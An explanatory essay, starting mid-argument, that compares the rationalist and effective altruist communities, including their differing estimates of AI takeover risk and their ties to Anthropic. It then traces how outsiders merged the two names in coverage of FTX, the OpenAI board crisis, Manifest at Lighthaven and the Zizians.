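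The guess of a third is close to the LessWrong figure for a plain yes, but no survey cited here supports the guess of a tenth. Averages also hide differences between cities. Wise says some cities have almost no overlap between the two communities, while others, especially in the Bay Area, have a lot.

### Do the names predict views on AI?

Forum users often say that rationalists are more pessimistic about AI than effective altruists, and the argument over one book seems to support this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent machine built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 per cent and wanted to try "everything and the kitchen sink" to reduce it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a prominent effective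 altruist, agreed with MacAskill in a review. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disputed much of that review but thought it got the most important part right.

How high people think the risk is affects what they think is worth doing. If every current plan is sure to fail, safety research at an AI company only makes a doomed project look responsible, and stopping is the only sensible policy. If the risk is 20 per cent, the same research might bring it down to 15, and so might better regulation or security. Someone who holds the second view can support a slowdown and still take a job at the company.

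On the EA Forum, under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill argued with a defender of the book. The defender doubted that anyone could be more than 90 per cent confident in all the assumptions behind a hopeful forecast, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book argues for a risk far above 10 per cent. He knew of nobody who put the risk that low and still thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it. Each thought the other was staking humanity's future on a single strategy.

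Rationalists also disagreed among themselves. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but much less coherent. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply written "as a fellow rationalist", expressed disappointment with the review. Collier explained in a comment on the reply that the objection was to the book's certainty, and that claiming an "unacceptably high chance" of everyone dying would have been fine. That position is closer to MacAskill's than to Yudkowsky's. Many other LessWrong readers don't focus on the subject, and 47.3 per cent of those who answered the 2024 survey said they were not members of the AI alignment community.

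On 19 November 2026, Williams (2026) wrote in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead.

Anthropic, the AI company, has close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, joined in January 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An EA Forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, criticised the company's staff for playing down the connection. Amodei had told *Wired* that "effective altruism" seemed a somewhat outdated term and that she didn't identify with it.

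These moves show that people in EA and at Anthropic know and trust each other, but not that the people who moved have become less willing to stop AI development. Someone who shares MacAskill's estimate of the risk could take such a job in good conscience, and would have had the same reason to take it before making friends there.

Soares also criticised Anthropic that day, on narrower grounds. Posting as So8res (2026), he noted in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the heads of AI companies admit a sizeable chance of destroying humanity, and say they build the technology because they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than their rivals. He was unsure whether that makes it right to build, but confident that anyone who builds it must also do everything possible to change those circumstances.

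Scott Alexander had been more sympathetic a month earlier in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which defended the companies' warnings as sincere, partly because their leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Soares could accept all of this, since his complaint is that the leaders don't act on what they believe. Still, one of the best-known rationalist writers had chosen to criticise the companies' leaders, and another to defend their sincerity.

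EA also faces the opposite accusation. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked it for promoting AI "doom". Both accusations fit some effective altruists, so the label alone is a poor guide to a person's views. It may become an even poorer one, because some of the people most worried about AI are dropping it. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, many who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

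A job at MIRI is a good clue that someone wants to halt AI development. Membership of either community is a much weaker one.

### Should effective altruists keep their distance?

In 2024, after Good Ventures had stopped funding rationalist projects, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit warned effective altruists to be careful about what they were leaving. He distinguished capital-R Rationality, the community, from small-r rationality, the skill of reasoning well. People might have good reasons to avoid the community, but EA had learned many of its thinking habits there. Kulveit therefore argued that effective altruists who left should put more effort into small-r rationality, since somebody would have to teach it.

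Critics answered that nobody was proposing to give up on reason. One, who disliked the rationalist community, compared being against rationality itself to being against kindness. This critic doubted that anyone knew enough about improving the world's reasoning to make it a good cause for EA, but still wanted effective altruists to make their own decisions rationally.

Kulveit agreed that almost nobody would reject rationality openly, and said the loss would come through neglect. A conference organiser might turn down a talk on prediction markets because it sounds like a LessWrong topic. A funder might refuse to pay for a website that teaches reasoning, because explaining the difference between the two kinds of rationality would be too much trouble. Someone might leave LessWrong essays off a reading list for beginners. These examples make the danger plausible, but he offered them as predictions,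 not as documented cases. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had voiced a related worry in 2022, that newcomers were adopting EA's beliefs without learning how to test them.

Another commenter thought EA could get what it needed from psychology, because small-r rationality was mostly Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on biases under a new name. Kulveit pointed to *The Handbook of Rationality*, an academic volume of 65 chapters. He judged at least half of them relevant to EA, and only about three were directly about Kahneman and Tversky. The handbook is a fair answer to the claim that psychology covers everything, but it also shows that effective altruists can learn a good deal about reasoning without going to LessWrong.

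Some rationalists wanted to leave for their own reasons. One of Kulveit's readers asked what rationalists still gained from EA, and thought the two communities together had done real harm, partly by supporting companies that were racing to build larger AI models. When Habryka stopped posting on the EA Forum, he wrote that EA was doing the world great harm and had no leadership or accountability to fix this. He recommended LessWrong instead.

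In *habryka's quick takes*, Habryka thanked several commenters by name and said the EA Forum had, at many points in its history, been one of the best places to think about important topics. He also urged its staff to separate from CEA. He thought most people would credit the Forum with more than 3 per cent of CEA's impact, and that 3 per cent of CEA's budget would pay for a great team.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand left effective altruism because she thought its members cared too little about the truth. She had written posts accusing EA's vegan advocates of not seeking it and calling this everyone's problem. *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024) introduces a podcast in which she and Telleen-Lawton, a friend, each tried to change the other's mind. He agreed that leaving was right for her but still believed in EA. In his own post about the conversation,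 *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, he explained that she quit when she felt people kept ignoring her warnings.

At least one disillusioned effective altruist had the opposite complaint, that LessWrong culture had "colonized" EA and that talk of AI had crowded out everything else. So some people want more distance because they find EA too much like LessWrong, and others because they find it too different. Wise's best guess is that organisations on both sides do better with some independence from each other. But the 2019 commenter who feared a discussion club had found that, outside the Bay Area, places seemed healthier and more productive when the same people ran both scenes.

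## How outsiders merged the names after FTX collapsed

Most outsiders never saw these arguments. They learned the two names from the news, and after FTX collapsed in November 2022, that coverage was mostly about things that had gone wrong.

### FTX

FTX, the crypto exchange Sam Bankman-Fried founded, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Reporters wrote about EA, with good reason, because Bankman-Fried's public tie was to that movement. He had met MacAskill over lunch in 2012 and taken up earning to give. He set up his trading firm, Alameda Research, with a handful of other effective altruists, and his grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, became one of the movement's largest donors.

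Sam Bankman-Fried's links to the rationalists were mostly financial, and the earliest was through Jaan Tallinn. According to Semafor's *Charity money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire*, Tallinn lent Alameda $110 million worth of Ether, a cryptocurrency, and Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent it $6 million in January 2018. The interest rate was 43 per cent, so these were investments rather than gifts.

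Semafor called both lenders backers of effective altruism. A commenter on the EA Forum called Tallinn "a big Rationalist donor", and the *Guardian* later called him an "EA/rationalism adherent". Tallinn has given to both communities, so none of these descriptions is false. But readers will get a different idea of who financed Bankman-Fried depending on which one they see.

The commenter was replying to someone who saw no reason to blame the rationalists for Bankman-Fried. They thought the shared social circle had probably made Tallinn's loan possible. But they added that Bankman-Fried never relied on the rationalist name once he was successful, and that he gave his existential-risk money to work on pandemics, not AI. The last point is wrong, because some of his money went to Lightcone for a website about AI alignment.

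Habryka says FTX granted Lightcone about $4 million, all in 2022. Lightcone had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mainly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and an office in Berkeley. FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit for Lightcone's purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy. Habryka says the deposit never belonged to Lightcone, and that the escrow company holding it could not reach anyone at FTX to return it.

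On 13 May 2024 the FTX estate sued. The court docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the claim as one for "fraudulent transfer". Bankruptcy law lets an estate recover money that a company gave away shortly before it failed, even from an honest charity, so that the creditors can share it. The term therefore does not necessarily accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reported that the estate wanted $4.9 million.

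The names were confusing even in the court papers. Lightcone was legally a project of CFAR, so CFAR, which organised workshops, became the first defendant in a lawsuit about a website and a hotel. The estate also sued a corporation called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. According to Habryka, that corporation had never done anything, and the most significant event in its history was his deposit of $50 into its bank account. A bankruptcy filing described the hotel as a planned retreat centre for the "Effective Altruist community". Anyone who relied on the court papers could reasonably have concluded that CFAR was an EA organisation.

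Habryka had offered the estate about $700,000, most of what Lightcone had left, and the estate rejected the offer without naming another figure. He had also not answered some of its letters in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait, advice he later thought was a mistake. Open Philanthropy declined to fund a settlement.

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, according to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Habryka calls that about half of what FTX had given, though it is nearer 40 per cent of the $4 million. Legal fees came to another 15 per cent. Tallinn, who had helped to start Alameda, provided the $1.7 million together with the parent organisation of his fund, SFF. He is holding back half of his future donations to Lightcone until he has recovered $1.29 million.

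Lightcone was one of many nonprofits that received FTX money. The *FTX examiner report*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. The American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, moved to repay everything it had received in 2022. Habryka put the sum at $22.5 million, more than five times Lightcone's grants.

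Readers seem to have noticed the difference too. Habryka thought the collapse had reduced traffic to practically everything near EA, but that LessWrong had lost much less than the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours. This is one person's impression, and he runs LessWrong, but it is consistent with the financial ties. FTX can fairly be described as an EA donor's fraud, while calling it a rationalist's fraud would rest on a loan to a different company and on grants that rationalists received.

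### OpenAI's board

A year later, on 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He was back within five days. Many reports blamed EA, and so did people close to the movement. Tallinn said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

Anyone who looks up the rationalists in an encyclopedia, however, may read that their movement was influential in the attempt to remove Altman. The source is a 2025 *New York Times* article by Cade Metz, published well over a year after the event. So both communities have now received credit or blame for the same decision.

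The directors' careers fit the first version better. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The rationalist connection is weaker. Habryka says that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was at his CFAR workshop in 2015, but that is poor evidence of why Sutskever voted to dismiss a colleague eight years later.

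None of this shows that either set of ideas caused the dismissal. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. That conclusion suited OpenAI, but it matches what the directors said at the time.

The rationalist version has another problem. Habryka also says that LessWrong's ideas heavily influenced OpenAI's founding team and early employees, and the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He wrote this while asking for donations, so he had an incentive to exaggerate the influence. But if he is even roughly right, people on both sides of the dispute had absorbed rationalist ideas, so those ideas cannot explain why some wanted Altman out and others wanted him back.

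Merging the names misled people differently here than it did with FTX. Toner's and McCauley's jobs were public, so readers could weigh them. The claim that "the movement" removed Altman is much bigger and hard to test, particularly when the movement has two names and a writer can switch between them.

### Lighthaven and Manifest

In June 2024 the *Guardian* published a story headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back." The group was Lightcone, and the "racist ties" were mostly to people who had spoken at conferences at Lighthaven, especially that month's Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The guests included Jonathan Anomaly, who had written a paper defending eugenics, and Stephen Hsu, a physicist whom critics accuse of promoting scientific racism.

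Protos retold the story for readers interested in crypto. It described the Lighthaven hotel as a venue for supporters of "longtermism", "rationalism" and "effective altruism", and for "right-wing fringe groups".

The headline combined several separate relationships into one. Bankman-Fried had given money to Lightcone, which rented its hotel to conference organisers, who invited the speakers. FTX had been bankrupt for a year and a half by the time of Manifest 2024, so its grants could not have been meant for that event. The *Guardian* corrected part of the article.

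Habryka, who replied only after publication, denied that any FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven. He was right about the purchase price, which came from a $20 million loan by a company of Tallinn's that also covered renovation. But his denial left out the deposit, which FTX paid to secure the sale, regardless of who owned that deposit afterwards. The *Guardian* was entitled to report the estate's court allegations, but its headline stated a disputed one as fact.

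Austin Chen, one of three organisers of Manifest, replied on the EA Forum with *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He had invited about 40 of the 60 or so special guests, and he defended all of them as people with something to add. The writer Richard Hanania, for example, had publicly supported prediction markets, although Chen found some of his Twitter posts distasteful. Chen had worried about having too many controversial guests and had tried to balance them with people who were "warm, kind and gracious".

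Chen thought the festival was mostly not an EA event. He guessed that 15 to 25 per cent of attendees called themselves effective altruists. Tickets and corporate sponsors had paid for the festival, with no money from EA funders. But he called the three organisers "proudly EA", and all of them had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. They also kept a list of people to turn away at the door because of past misconduct in the rationalist and EA communities. Bankman-Fried and other EA donors had backed Manifold, the prediction-market company that co-organised the festival.

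The label "EA conference" would have fit the people who ran Manifest, but not its programme or funding. "Rationalist conference" would also have fit only partly. The listed speakers included Yudkowsky, Hanson and Scott Alexander, but also the election forecaster Nate Silver and the founder of a betting exchange.

Effective altruists disagreed sharply in the comments about the event. A black attendee had nearly stayed away because of Hanania, and had walked past a conversation in which somebody asked Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee had enjoyed the festival and found many of the "edgy" guests kind, but asked others not to treat people's discomfort as a lack of curiosity. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, just the sort of person Manifest's organizers wanted, gave the edgy guests as the reason for not going. Someone else defended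 Hanania's invitation, saying that he tells his right-wing readers where they are wrong.

In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, a reviewer on the same forum thought some of the *Guardian*'s examples were unfair and had seen no strong evidence of wrongdoing by Lightcone, but agreed that the event had given a platform to a lot of problematic people. The reviewer also recalled that EA Forum readers had mostly voted down a post arguing for having more children by Malcolm and Simone Collins, two of the disputed guests.

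Some readers saw the quarrel as one between rationalists and effective altruists, with EA as the side that cares about whom it associates with. One commenter rightly objected that Chen, an effective altruist, was hardly a typical rationalist. Chen had judged guests by their best ideas, a principle many people associate with rationalists, but he and his critics all had some claim to be called effective altruists. The quarrel was at least partly within EA, and outsiders who blamed "the rationalists" for the guest list overlooked that Chen had written it.

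### The Zizians

In the next case, early in 2025, police in several American states were investigating four killings in which they suspected a small group of vegan anarchists around a blogger called Ziz LaSota. Outsiders called the group "Zizians". Its members had met in and around the Bay Area rationalist community and then turned against it. They accused rationalist organisations of discriminating against transgender people, of using donors' money to pay off someone who had alleged sexual misconduct, and of ignoring animals in their plans for friendly AI.

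The Associated Press, the *Independent* and others described the group as a cult or cult-like, and the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe* compared it to the Manson Family. Most accounts described it as an offshoot of the rationalists. EA had less to do with the story, even though animal welfare is one of its main causes, because the group's quarrel was with rationalist institutions. The best-known response therefore came from a rationalist, CFAR director Anna Salamon, who likened the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

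"Rationalist offshoot" accurately describes where these people met and learned their vocabulary. It may also reflect something real about the setting, since several rationalists have had mental-health crises, partly because they believed they were among the few who could save humanity. But the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the group was acting for the rationalists, whom it regarded as enemies. Calling the group an EA offshoot as well would not further explain the killings.

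### Four essays and four names

By the autumn of 2026 AI was a major political subject, and writers explaining where the warnings about it came from had several names to choose from. Their essays are useful here as examples of how the names were used, not as evidence about the communities.

Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, a primer for general readers, uses the rationalist name for nearly everything. Kleske traces the "intellectual DNA" of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to the movement, and the chapter on Bankman-Fried's fall is headed "When the Money Dried Up: FTX and the Crisis of Faith". The first half of the heading is fair, because FTX had been one of Lightcone's three main funders and Lightcone's yearly spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million. But the crisis of faith in the second half was EA's, not the rationalists', since effective altruists had held up Bankman-Fried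 as a model and had to ask whether their ideas had encouraged him.

Kleske also writes that Lightcone bought Lighthaven with about $3 million in crowdfunding. The hotel actually cost $16.5 million, and Lightcone asked the public for $3 million two years later to keep itself running. The error is small, but it leaves out Tallinn's loan, one of the clearest connections between the rationalists and a donor whom others call an effective altruist.

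Torres and Gebru had popularised the seven-part acronym TESCREAL, but that September Torres used only one of its parts, EA. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) holds EA responsible for Bankman-Fried and describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". EA is the natural name to use there, because the essay is about the large amount of money that Anthropic's sale of shares might bring to EA causes. Kleske's readers and Torres's readers could each conclude that a different movement had produced Anthropic.

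Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, mostly writes about a "subculture" whose alumni work at the AI companies, the safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations. He says they are a social scene of friends, funders and lovers, not a secret society. That describes them better than a membership label does, but it is so broad that it puts a researcher who quit Anthropic over the danger of AI in the same story as a violent splinter group.

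The fourth name is "AI Safety". Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, uses it for Yudkowsky's circle and treats everyone else in the field as cover for that circle. This is the least informative of the four names because thousands of people work on making AI systems safe, many at universities and government institutes, and most of them are not part of the Berkeley social scene.

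### Why the names stay merged

Outsiders merge the names partly because the communities share buildings and donors. A reporter who visits Lighthaven may find a rationalist meetup one weekend and an AI safety conference the next, with some of the same people at both. Sympathetic outsiders merge the names too. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, said that officials and researchers in China sorted the risks of AI much as "a LessWrong post or an EA Forum post" would. The difference between the forums did not matter for his purpose, and they do resemble each other on AI risk.

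Members add to the confusion by disowning the names. A rationalist may say that Bankman-Fried was EA's problem, while an effective altruist may say that Hanania is the rationalists' problem. Others say they are only "adjacent". Ellen Huet, who reported on both groups for *Bloomberg Businessweek*, wrote that "the borders of any community this pedantic can be difficult to define". With so many people disclaiming the names, journalists may stop taking disclaimers seriously, including the true ones.

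Critics also have a legitimate reason to use one name for both communities. If a donor, a landlord, a website and a conference all belong to one circle of friends, treating them separately lets everyone pass responsibility to somebody else. One commenter in the exchange about Bankman-Fried made this argument against their own side, saying that the rationalists had given EA goodwill and labour, run events with it and taken its funders' money, and so should accept a share of the blame for what it did.

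That argument works only for people who had some part in the events. Reporters could avoid most of the trouble by naming the organisation and whoever paid for it, but a description like "festival by prediction-market company at hotel let by operator of LessWrong" makes a poor headline.
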